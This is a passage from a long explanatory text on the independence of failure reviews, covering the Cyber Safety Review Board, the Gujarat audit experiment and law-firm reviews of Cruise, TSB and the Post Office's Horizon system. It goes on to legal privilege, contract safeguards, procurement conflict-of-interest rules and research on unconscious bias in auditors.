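The CSRB had 20 members from government and industry, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Push to Revive Cyber Safety Review Board*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that defends civilian networks, managed and funded it. Jeff Greene led the White House team that drafted the order creating the board, and he later served as a member. His *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025) explains that the designers modeled the board loosely on the NTSB but gave it no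 power to compel cooperation.

The CSRB's best-known review concerned Microsoft. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into Exchange Online, the company's hosted email service, and stole tens of thousands of emails from senior US government accounts. In its March 2024 report, the CSRB concluded that the intrusion had been preventable, criticised Microsoft's security culture and revealed serious errors that the company had not disclosed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told all staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority.

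Greene counts this as a major success, though he helped to build the board, and a memo from the chief executive only starts a change in culture. Still, the board got a very large company to cooperate with an embarrassing inquiry without having any legal powers. Microsoft had good reason to help, since the US government was both the victim and its customer. Greene expects another company to refuse eventually, and wants the board to have a limited power to demand evidence, perhaps with outside officials approving each use.

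The mixed membership also created conflicts of interest, which were more awkward to handle. A board that investigates a cloud email service needs people who have run one, and most of them work for Microsoft or its competitors. Microsoft can object if a competitor's security chief stays on the review, since a rival would be judging it and learning its secrets, but if she stands aside, the board loses one of the few members who could tell a bad design from an ordinary one. Greene acknowledges that members often had to recuse themselves, and proposes letting the board appoint temporary voting members with the right expertise for a particular review.

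MeriTalk also reports complaints about how the board chose its members and cases. Its first two reports covered a flaw in Log4j, a very widely used piece of software, and the hacking group Lapsus$. Greene now thinks the second was a poor choice, because industry already knew the group well and the government had little to add. Even the board's supporters could be vague about its record. In a letter that appears in Falls Church News-Press' *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025), four senators credit the board with work on the 2020 SolarWinds hack, which is not among the three reviews that Greene says it completed.

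Greene regrets the link to CISA most of all. In late 2024 the board began to review Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, while CISA was helping the telephone companies deal with it. The companies worried that CISA would share what they told it with the board, and Greene, who was then at CISA, spent weeks assuring them that it wouldn't. Some were more comfortable talking to the FBI and the National Security Agency. England's CQC had the same worry about absorbing HSSIB.

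The CSRB never finished its Salt Typhoon review. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including the CSRB. In a memo, the acting secretary gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The hackers had targeted Trump, among others, and investigators knew by then of intrusions at nine or more telecommunications companies.

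The next month a senior official said the department planned to reinstate the board "at the right time". In September 2025 Greene wrote that it still had no members, although the executive order remained in force. A year later Mother Jones still described the board as cut by the administration. The White House has since begun to rebuild CISA, which lost about a third of its workforce, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* does not list a new review board among the measures.

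How permanent a standing body is depends on its legal basis. British ministers could not abolish the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) without going through Parliament. The US Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) rested on an executive order, and the Department of Homeland Security, which housed it, could dismiss all its members with a memo. Anyone who relies on such a body should find out who can dismiss its members and whether an unfinished investigation would continue if they were dismissed.

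### Paying for the review: the Gujarat experiment

Who should pay for a review depends on more than the payer's distance from the failure. The Columbia board's operating money came through NASA, but NASA put it into a separate budget that Gehman oversaw, so the board could pay for its own tests without asking the agency's managers each time. The payer's control over the money probably matters more than whose money it is, and an experiment on pollution audits in India provides unusually good evidence for this.

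Since 1996, factories in the state of Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit firm could not work for the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet factories, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one would have cost up to about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

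Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for the new rules, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
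2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work with a small margin.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

At the end, the researchers sent the same engineers to a sample of the other factories to check the accuracy of ordinary audits. About 29 per cent of the readings in those audits falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. For soot and dust, the auditors reported 7 per cent of factories over the limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

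Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a factory falsely as compliant, which cut the share of false readings from 29 per cent to roughly 5 per cent. The factories responded by reducing their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they too reported more truthfully at the factories with the new rules. So the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest auditors. This matters to anyone who relies on a reviewer's reputation, because a firm that does honest work for one client can still do bad work for another.

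Duflo and colleagues tested the four measures as one package, so a commissioner can't learn from the experiment which of them mattered most. There is some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. They also think the measures depend on one another. For example, a higher fee without any re-checks would leave a factory free to bribe its auditor, and re-checks would do little good if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win their next job. They also warn that the findings may not apply in other industries or countries.

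A review of a single failure can't be rechecked as fully as a pollution audit, because an engineer can measure the smoke again but no instrument will show whether a manager ignored a warning. A second team can still repeat a good part of most reviews by taking a random fifth of the logs, emails and interview recordings and seeing whether it gets the same times, the same number of people affected and the same list of who knew what.

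A company that has to pay for its own review could give the whole fee in advance to a university or an industry body, which would then pick the reviewer from a list of qualified people and keep some money back for a second team. The size of the fee also matters, because a reviewer paid for two weeks of work on a failure that took three years to develop will have to take the company's word for most of what happened.

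### When the firm pays and the regulator chooses

British financial regulators use a simpler arrangement, called a skilled person review. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority or the Prudential Regulation Authority can require an expert report on a bank, an insurer or another firm that it regulates. The skilled person is typically an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The regulator decides what the report covers and receives it. Either the regulator appoints the reviewer directly, or the regulated firm hires one that the regulator has nominated or approved. The regulated firm pays in both cases.

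This removes some of the freedom that led to false reports in Gujarat. A bank can't shop around for the most forgiving reviewer if the regulator can reject its choice, and it can't narrow the questions to suit itself. But a reviewer whom the bank proposed still owes the job to the bank. Direct appointment by the regulator solves that problem, though a large consulting firm may still hope to sell the same bank other services next year. The system also has no equivalent of Gujarat's random assignment or routine re-checks, so it may not reduce false reports by as much.

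Many companies have no regulator with this power and negotiate terms directly with whoever examines them, as AI companies mostly do with their evaluators. They could still give up part of the choice. After a failure that hurt its customers, for instance, a company could propose three reviewers and let the customers' representatives pick one or reject all three. The contract could fix the fee, let the reviewer speak to those representatives without the company present, and bar the reviewer from taking other work from the company for two years. A reviewer that depends on the company for most of its income would probably reject those terms, which is useful to learn before the review begins.

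## Reviews run by law firms and consultants

After a serious failure, companies that can choose their own reviewers often hire a law firm, which may work with engineers, accountants or specialists in tracing hackers. These outside teams can start within days, while the company's own staff are still making repairs. They also have skills that few companies keep in-house, such as reviewing 200,000 emails in a few weeks or reconstructing a crash from sensor data.

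The other attraction of hiring a law firm is legal privilege, which can cover some of the work that other experts do for the lawyers. A company that expects its customers to sue would rather have its lawyers commission any embarrassing analysis, because privilege may keep the customers from obtaining it.

### What the client controls

The contract for a law firm's review is an engagement letter. A director who took no part in the company's response to the failure is a better person to sign it for the company than the head of the legal department, who is the obvious choice but may have advised on that response. The reviewers should report to the same director.

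Lawyers who need technical help often hire a specialist jointly with the client. After a hacker broke into the American bank Capital One in 2019, the bank and its law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, signed an agreement with the security company Mandiant, according to Byte Back's *Breach Report in Capital One Litigation Not Privileged* (2020). Mandiant wrote its report at the lawyers' direction. This arrangement helps the company claim privilege later, but it also lets the lawyers decide what the specialist writes down.

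The client usually hears the findings first, often in a spoken briefing, which leaves no early draft for an opponent to demand in court. Briefings let a company fix urgent problems without waiting for the final report. They also let the company dispute findings before they are written down, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

The finished report normally belongs to the client, which also decides whether to give up legal privilege over it. A law firm owes its duty to the client and can't publish a finding just because it thinks the public should know. Clients can generally dismiss their lawyers at any time, and consultants' contracts commonly allow termination at short notice. So unless the contract changes the usual terms, the organisation under review can withhold the report or end the work before the report is finished.

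### Cruise: a candid report with a generous conclusion

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a San Francisco crossing and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi ran over her, stopped for an instant, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

Cruise employees met several government agencies the next day. More than 100 employees had already learned of the dragging, but nobody raised it in the meetings. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let the officials ask questions. Poor internet connections disrupted the video in three meetings. In one of them, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, an engineer also paused the video at the moment of impact and never restarted it. On 24 October the California Department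 of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused it of failing to disclose the dragging.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel the following day. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with another state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, is dated three months after the suspension. Quinn Emanuel represented Cruise and GM jointly, and Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise paid. The lawyers had unlimited access to the company's staff and documents. They reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, and briefed both companies' boards during the review.

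Quinn Emanuel's lawyers used this access well, working out almost to the minute who had learned of the dragging and when, and quoting executives' private messages. They found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed the taxi for the whole accident. Cruise kept showing reporters a video that ended before the dragging, even after it had the full one. It also left a paralegal to prepare its written crash reports to NHTSA with little supervision from its lawyers, and the first two reports did not mention the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

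But Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead the regulators, mainly because employees had tried to play the full video and had sent a copy to NHTSA the same day. It did not interview any of the officials before reaching this view, and it discounted some evidence that two senior employees had been relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging. It also couldn't interview several people who had worked at the scene, partly because Cruise had since laid off nearly a quarter of its workforce.

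A separate firm, Exponent, investigated the technical cause and traced the dragging to the software's mistake about where the taxi had hit the woman. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the collision software relied on detected little more than her raised leg. The software lost track of her position and classified the impact as a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the taxi was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so it set off again and reached 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped for good only after its wheel sensors gave conflicting readings and the software registered a fault. Exponent thought that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the woman either, but that an alert one would have known something had happened and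 would not have driven on.

Exponent relied on Cruise's data and said it could not guarantee their accuracy or completeness. It did not examine Cruise's safety culture or wider safety systems, and Quinn Emanuel did not examine the safety of the vehicles. The two firms explained why the taxi moved and why Cruise kept quiet about it, but neither assessed whether Cruise had been ready to run taxis without drivers.

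Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's, although GM was also its client and had urged Cruise to mention the dragging in its third report to NHTSA. Smith, who writes about automated driving at Stanford, also objected to the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis, which hide even the number of exterior views that the taxi's cameras can capture.

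The official findings came later and were harsher about what Cruise knew. In its *Consent Order* of September 2024, which imposed a $1.5 million penalty, NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed both incomplete reports. Two months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It paid a $500,000 fine in return for deferred prosecution.

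This doesn't prove that Quinn Emanuel was wrong. No court tried the case, and to avoid a trial a company may admit to more than a jury would have found. The charge also concerned the written reports, whereas Quinn Emanuel's conclusion rested mostly on the meetings and the video. But Quinn Emanuel had already published nearly all of the damaging facts. Cruise later had to partly concede the inference drawn from them, which is where a lawyer has the most room to favor a client.

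The report also took the place of a public investigation. San Francisco asked the California Public Utilities Commission to gather more evidence of its own. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, noted in its filing that even Cruise conceded that good faith was irrelevant to whether it had broken the commission's rule. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024) reported that the commission refused to order an independent investigation and fined Cruise $112,500. According to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*, the fine was $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which, in the judge's view, Cruise had failed to give a full account.

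### TSB: a board publishes criticism of itself

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform. Sabis, the technology company of TSB's Spanish parent, Sabadell, had built the platform and was to run it. After the move, up to 1.9 million people could not bank online, some for several weeks, according to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*.

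TSB's board commissioned a review from the law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB (2019) published that November, 19 months after the migration. The lawyers concluded that the bank had gone live with a system that was "neither stable nor complete", and that Sabis had not been ready to operate it. They also criticised the board that had hired them. Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds* quotes their view that the directors had asked some pertinent questions but had not put certain "common sense challenges" to the executives.

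The board's chairman, Richard Meddings, said that the report "doesn't paint the full picture", and *TSB board 'lacked common sense' in lead-up to IT meltdown* (Williams, 2019) reported that the board disagreed with some of the findings. *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (Scottish Financial Review, 2019) recorded a former board member's response that, if the findings were right, Sabis had tested only one of TSB's two new data centres and nobody had told the directors. This is a fair defence on the testing, but a director doesn't need inside information to ask how anyone knows that a new system will cope with every customer at once.

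In December 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB a total of £48.65 million for failing to organise and control the migration adequately and to manage the risks of relying on its supplier, Sabis. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for his part in the failure to supervise Sabis properly.

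The regulators' findings were consistent with what the law firm had reported three years earlier, which suggests that the board had commissioned a useful and critical report on a migration it had itself approved. The directors may simply have wanted the truth, as Meddings said. They also knew that the regulators had opened their own investigation in 2018, and a report that spared the board would have looked very bad once the regulators published theirs.

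### Second Sight and the Post Office

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by what became Fujitsu, in its British branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office made the sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, pay these shortfalls, and prosecuted many of them itself. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

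Under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office appointed a small firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, in July 2012. It promised the firm unrestricted access to its documents, according to the final report (Second Sight, 2015). Second Sight's draft *Initial Complaint Review and Mediation Scheme Briefing Report* states that this included legally privileged documents and that the Post Office would not limit the scope of the work. The stated terms were better than those of most hired reviewers.

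Second Sight said in its interim report of July 2013 that it had found no system-wide fault so far, but it disclosed two defects that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office then set up a mediation scheme for sub-postmasters with complaints, and Second Sight examined their cases. A chronology in a witness statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) lists further reports from the firm in July 2014, August 2014 and April 2015.

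The dispute over access concerned the prosecutions, because the accountants wanted the Post Office's complete legal files to judge whether it had convicted innocent people. Second Sight told a committee of MPs that it needed the files without redactions, and contrasted the Post Office's public commitment to identifying miscarriages of justice with the company's position in a letter of January 2015. The promise of unrestricted access had very little effect, because the Post Office kept the files and nobody else could order it to hand them over.

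In March 2015 the Post Office closed the working group that oversaw the mediation scheme and ended Second Sight's engagement. It did so the day before Second Sight's report was due, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office ends working group for IT system investigation*. The sub-postmasters' campaign group said the Post Office was refusing to hand over a backlog of documents. The Post Office replied that it knew of no significant outstanding requests and denied trying to suppress the report.

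Second Sight delivered its final report on 9 April anyway. It thought that Horizon generally worked well, but that the Post Office had often failed to find out why money appeared to be missing before it demanded repayment or prosecuted. In a briefing paper, *Chairman's Meeting with Second Sight*, the Post Office said it found the charge of "institutional blindness" hard to understand, since Second Sight had also thanked Post Office staff for their hard work.

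The Post Office (2015) wrote a formal reply to Second Sight's final report and marked the reply confidential. It did not put the report on its website and tried to keep it from the government, its only shareholder, according to Post Office Scandal's *Second Sight's final report*, a page by a journalist who had obtained and published a copy.

The courts could compel the disclosure of evidence that Second Sight could only request. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls, that its earliest version was not remotely robust, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and held that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the system. Parliament overturned hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

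Evidence at the appeals and the public inquiry showed that the Post Office, despite the promise of privileged documents, did not show Second Sight a key piece of legal advice. A week after Second Sight's interim report, a barrister named Simon Clarke had advised the Post Office that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had known about bugs and kept them from the courts. With this advice, Second Sight's accountants could have raised the alarm about the convictions in 2013. The sub-postmasters' lawyers did not get it until 2020.

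### The three cases compared

The reviews look rather different when set against the six questions of independence.

| | Cruise | TSB | Post Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | Cruise and GM | TSB's board | The Post Office, at MPs' request |
| Who pays? | Cruise | TSB | The Post Office |
| Who sets the questions? | The clients; Quinn Emanuel added Cruise's dealings with the media | TSB's board | Second Sight, under the original promises |
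| Who controls the evidence? | Cruise, which opened its files | TSB and Sabis | The Post Office, which withheld legal files |
| Who can change or stop the report? | The clients; Cruise published it, with redactions in Exponent's part | TSB, which published it and disagreed in public | The Post Office, which ended the work and did not publish the final report |
| What part did the reviewers have in the failure? | None known, but GM was also a client | None known | None known |

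The Post Office controlled the evidence for its review and could end the reviewers' contract, and it used both powers when the investigation became dangerous to it. Cruise and TSB had similar powers but mostly didn't use them. A reader who looked only at the first three rows would still probably trust the Post Office's review the most, because MPs had asked for it and the reviewers were promised that they could set its scope.

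Cruise and TSB also had less to gain than the Post Office from using their contractual powers over reviewers. Cruise couldn't carry passengers in driverless cars in California until it had satisfied the DMV, and TSB's regulators were already looking into the same events. Nobody had similar power over the Post Office. An unfavourable report also threatened the Post Office with far more than embarrassment, because it had used Horizon data to send people to prison. These pressures quite possibly mattered more than anything in the contracts.

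### How privilege shapes what reviewers write

Two American rules keep many of these reports out of court. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between clients and lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared because of expected litigation. These rules can protect an expert's report on how a hacker got in and what the company should have done about it. They don't make the underlying facts secret, so a company can't refuse to say when the hacker got in merely because it has told its lawyer.

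The Capital One case tested the limits of work-product protection. The bank had hired Mandiant before the breach to respond to such incidents. After the breach, it signed a new agreement with Mandiant through its law firm for some of the same services. When customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report, Capital One refused to hand it over. Magistrate Judge John Anderson ordered it to do so on 26 May 2020 (Sidley, *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*), and a district judge upheld the order a month later (Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report*, 2020).

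The test was whether Mandiant would have written a substantially similar report if nobody had expected a lawsuit. Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* explains that Capital One's long relationship with Mandiant weighed heavily because it suggested the bank wanted the report for business reasons. Capital One also weakened its case by initially treating Mandiant's retainer as a business expense and by giving the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

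The ruling creates some bad incentives. A company that wants to keep its next report out of court might hire a firm that has never seen its network, pay it from the legal budget and show the report to almost nobody. A company that has retained a good firm in advance, as security experts would recommend, may find it harder to protect the report. JD Supra's *Capital One Court Sends Mixed Signals* made this criticism at the time, but argued that some simple precautions could let companies retain a firm in advance and still protect its report.

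Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed people who work on breaches and found that lawyers do act on such incentives. To keep an investigation confidential, they may tell the technical firm to leave out recommendations, stop it talking directly to the client's engineers or restrict who sees its conclusions. Some ask for no written report. As a result, the engineers responsible for preventing another breach may never find out exactly what allowed the first. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), an early summary of the research, reports its conclusion that these lawyers "frequently undermine" the long-term security of their clients and of society.

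*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion study, drew on 69 expert interviews and examined the influence of insurers as well as lawyers. Interviews are useful for discovering such practices but poor for measuring how widespread they are, and nobody has counted the breaches that a fuller report would have prevented. The problem also depends on the legal system. Woods told The Stack that the extreme version is much less common in Britain, where lawsuits over breaches matter less.

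Defenders of privilege reply that without it, some firms would not investigate at all. If the other side could use every frank sentence as evidence, a cautious lawyer would advise the client to fix the fault and write nothing down. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* cites American rulings that are more flexible than the Capital One decision. Under these rulings, an investigation with business purposes can still be privileged if preparing for litigation was a key reason for it.

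I find this reply persuasive only for some investigations.

If privilege encourages any investigations that wouldn't otherwise happen, they are probably into questions such as why managers ignored a warning. A company can fix a fault without asking that question, and the answer may be worth millions to the people suing it. By contrast, a company with a hacker in its network has to find out how the hacker got in, whether or not privilege protects the findings, and the Capital One court thought the bank would have wanted much the same report anyway.

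Privilege can also keep a report from people inside the organisation. In 2015 the Post Office's new chairman, Tim Parker, asked a barrister, Jonathan Swift, to review how the company had handled the sub-postmasters' complaints. Parker told the public inquiry that he had not shown the report to the board, because the company's chief lawyer had advised him to keep it privileged. The directors were then responsible for decisions about Horizon without having read Swift's report.

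Troutman Pepper's *Evaluating Stand-Alone Privilege for Cybersecurity Info* (2019) discusses one proposed solution, a privilege that would cover security information whether or not a lawyer was involved. This would remove the reason for routing an engineer's work through a law firm, but outsiders might learn even less unless the law also required companies to disclose the basic facts.

A company can already choose to give up privilege. Every page of Quinn Emanuel's report carries a notice that it is privileged and confidential, but Cruise published it anyway. The Department of Justice later counted the publication in Cruise's favour, along with a limited waiver that let prosecutors see certain privileged documents. If prosecutors and regulators consistently reward openness, more companies may decide it is worth the risk of a lawsuit.

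### Clauses to put in the contract

Three cases can illustrate that contract terms matter, but they can't prove it. All three are famous, two of the companies published their reports voluntarily, and the outside pressures on each differed. Nobody knows how many damning reports by hired reviewers remain unpublished. Even so, the cases suggest what whoever commissions a review should settle before the work begins.

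The client should be able to end the contract with its reviewers only for a serious breach, such as leaking evidence, and only if someone outside the company agrees. For Second Sight, that person could have been the retired judge who chaired the working group. If the contract ends early, the reviewers should keep their working papers and the right to deliver their findings.

A promise of "unrestricted access" needs a list of the records it covers, a deadline for handing them over and a named person who settles disputes. The reviewers should also be able to list in their report every request that was refused. If the company plans redundancies, it should make the people involved available for interview before they leave. This might have prevented some of the gaps in Quinn Emanuel's review.

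The scope of a review should let the reviewers follow the evidence into matters the client didn't mention, as Quinn Emanuel did with Cruise's statements to the press. If a parent company is also a client, the contract should include its emails and executives in the review. Where two firms divide the work, someone has to check that at least one of them is covering the most important question.

The company may ask the reviewers to correct factual errors in a draft, but it should do so in writing, and the reviewers should record each request and what they did about it. People the report criticises should get the same chance to respond as the directors who commissioned it.

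The review contract should set a publication date and limit redactions to specific grounds, such as personal data or an unfixed security flaw. An outsider should approve each redaction, because companies tend to treat almost anything about their products as confidential. If the client disagrees with the findings, it can publish its objections alongside them, as TSB's chairman in effect did.

The company can hire one firm to defend it in court and another to establish the facts, and agree at the start to waive any legal privilege over the factual report. Its lawyers will warn that the waiver could help the people suing the company. If the board decides to keep the report privileged for that reason, it should say so publicly at the start and not call the work an independent review.

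## Reviewers who had a part in what they review

Good contract terms protect reviewers from pressure from the client, but they don't help if the reviewers have their own reasons to prefer one explanation. An engineer who designed a failed valve would rather find that a technician fitted it badly. She also knows more about the valve than anyone else, so a commissioner who excludes her completely may never learn why it failed.

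A reviewer has prior involvement if they helped build, approve, operate, test or review what failed. A reviewer without prior involvement can be just as biased if they compete with the technology's maker or hope to work for it.

| Reviewer's connection | What the reviewer knows | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Built it | How the parts should work, and which shortcuts the designers took | Suspects the users or the maintenance before the design |
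| Approved it | What evidence the decision-makers had | Regards that evidence as adequate and the failure as unforeseeable |
| Operated it | What happens on an ordinary day, including faults nobody reports | Suspects the design or the training before the operators |
| Tested it | How it behaves near its limits, and what the tests left out | Favours causes that no test could have caught |
| Reviewed it before | Its history, and which earlier advice the owner ignored | Defends the earlier findings |
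| Competes with its maker | How similar products solve the same problem | Judges the maker harshly, except for flaws that its own product shares |
| Hopes for work from its maker | The technology in general, and sometimes the company | Softens criticism of whoever will award the work |

Each person's interests make these biases likely, but some people will resist them. The biases also differ from person to person, so two reviewers with opposite interests may catch each other's omissions.

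Testers who approved a product have a stake in any review of its failure, but they are easy to mistake for independent reviewers because they neither made the product nor used it. Suppose a laboratory passes a lift's brakes after testing them with the car half full, and the brakes later fail when the car is full. If the laboratory investigates the failure, it will probably look at the maintenance records before its own test, even though it knows it never tried a full car.

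The question of prior involvement also arises when a company uses an AI model to help analyse an incident that the same model caused.

### The test in US procurement rules

The US government buys a lot of advice from companies that also sell it products, and its purchasing rules offer a useful test for conflicts of interest. The rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Lawyers divide "organizational conflicts of interest" into three types, which took shape through case law, according to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a rule that three federal agencies proposed that January, defines them roughly as follows:

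- **Impaired objectivity:** a company has a financial or other interest that could keep it from giving the government impartial advice.
- **Unequal access to information:** a company has information from the government that other bidders lack and that could help it win a contract.
- **Biased ground rules:** a company has influenced the requirements or selection criteria for a contract that it may then compete for.

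These definitions are not yet in the FAR. The government began rewriting the whole regulation in 2025, and the new Part 3, where the definitions would have gone, leaves the subject to "subsequent policy", according to the Department of Commerce's *PM 2026-06 FAR RFO Deviation* (2025). The existing rules on identifying and resolving these conflicts remain in subpart 9.5 (*9.500 Scope of subpart*, edition effective from March 2026). One of them bars a contractor from evaluating its own offers, or a competitor's, without proper safeguards for objectivity.

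That text may soon change too. On 18 September 2026 the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, proposed a new Part 9, with comments due by 19 October, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Meanwhile, nearly all agencies have adopted temporary versions of the rewritten parts, so a bidder has to check which text its agency is using.

Anyone choosing a reviewer can still use the three types as a practical test. Suppose a federal agency pays a firm to test new software that determines who qualifies for disability payments. The firm approves it, and within a month the software has wrongly stopped payments to 6,000 people. The firm offers to investigate the failure at a discount, since it already knows the code.

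A firm's objectivity is clearly impaired when it reviews the failure of a system it tested. Poor testing is one possible explanation for the failure, and if the firm reached that conclusion, it would have to criticize its own work in writing, where future clients could read it.

The firm also has months of test records that rival bidders haven't seen. Under the 2025 proposal, an advantage that comes only from earlier government work is "natural" and not automatically unfair. The agency can remove much of this advantage by giving every bidder the same records.

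The ground rules become biased if the firm helps write the terms of reference. It might suggest that the review cover only events from launch day onward, which would leave out earlier testing. The same problem arises later if the firm's report recommends another year of tests and the firm then bids to run them. The agency could prevent this by barring the firm from that contract, a remedy in the existing rules that the proposal would keep.

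The proposal also describes firewalls, which keep sensitive information away from people who could misuse it. A firewall between the firm's testers and its reviewers would do little to make the reviewers objective. They would still be judging their own employer, so the agency should hire reviewers from outside the firm.

Procurement officials have a different priority because they must also protect fair competition between bidders. The 2025 proposal would let them accept impaired objectivity where the risk to the work is low and the expected benefit outweighs that risk. This may be sensible for routine advice, but an agency pays for a review of a failure largely to get an objective assessment.

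### Bias without intent

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals with a conflict of interest are often unaware of how far it has compromised them. These professionals often say, sincerely, that they can put the conflict aside.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this in three experiments. In the first, 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in each case had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they worked for an outside investor considering investing in it. Those in the role of the company's auditor approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor.

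This difference is modest and only just statistically significant. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not significantly. Still, nobody in the experiment stood to gain from approving the accounts, and the auditors had good reason to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had just signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias".

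The second experiment tested whether people can drop a bias when they are paid to. It put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and their two agents, to negotiate the sale of a company. The agents advised their clients and also gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, which they were told to make as impartial as possible. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate came within $3 million of $14 million, the value given by eight professors of accounting and finance.

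The sellers' agents gave an average estimate of $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. Both groups knew their roles had influenced them somewhat, but they badly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors'.

Some agents received a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and others a small payment with the hope of more business from the client. The form of payment made no significant difference to their private estimates. In the third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received the same flat fee, but some never met their client while others spent a few minutes getting to know them. The sellers' agents again gave higher estimates, $16.5 million against $11.3 million, and getting to know the client made no significant difference.

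These findings are compatible with the pollution audits in Gujarat, where a package of reforms that included a new way of paying auditors made their reports far more truthful. The Gujarat researchers measured what auditors reported, while the private estimates show what the agents believed. Money may strongly influence what reviewers are willing to write, while taking one side's part changes what they think is true. If so, a fixed fee would solve only part of the problem.

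The laboratory evidence has limits. Each of the last two experiments had only 56 agents in six conditions, about nine in each, so it could easily have missed a real effect of pay or friendship. None of the participants investigated a failure, and most were in their early twenties and had been on their client's side for less than an afternoon. An engineer who has defended a design for six years may well be more biased, although she also has professional standards that the students didn't have.

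A commissioner should at least stop relying on candidates' assurances. Someone who can't tell that she is biased will honestly say that she isn't.

### Challenger and the case for insiders

Insiders know which records exist and can tell when an answer is evasive. They also hear things that colleagues wouldn't tell a stranger. The inquiry into the space shuttle Challenger disaster shows how much this can help.

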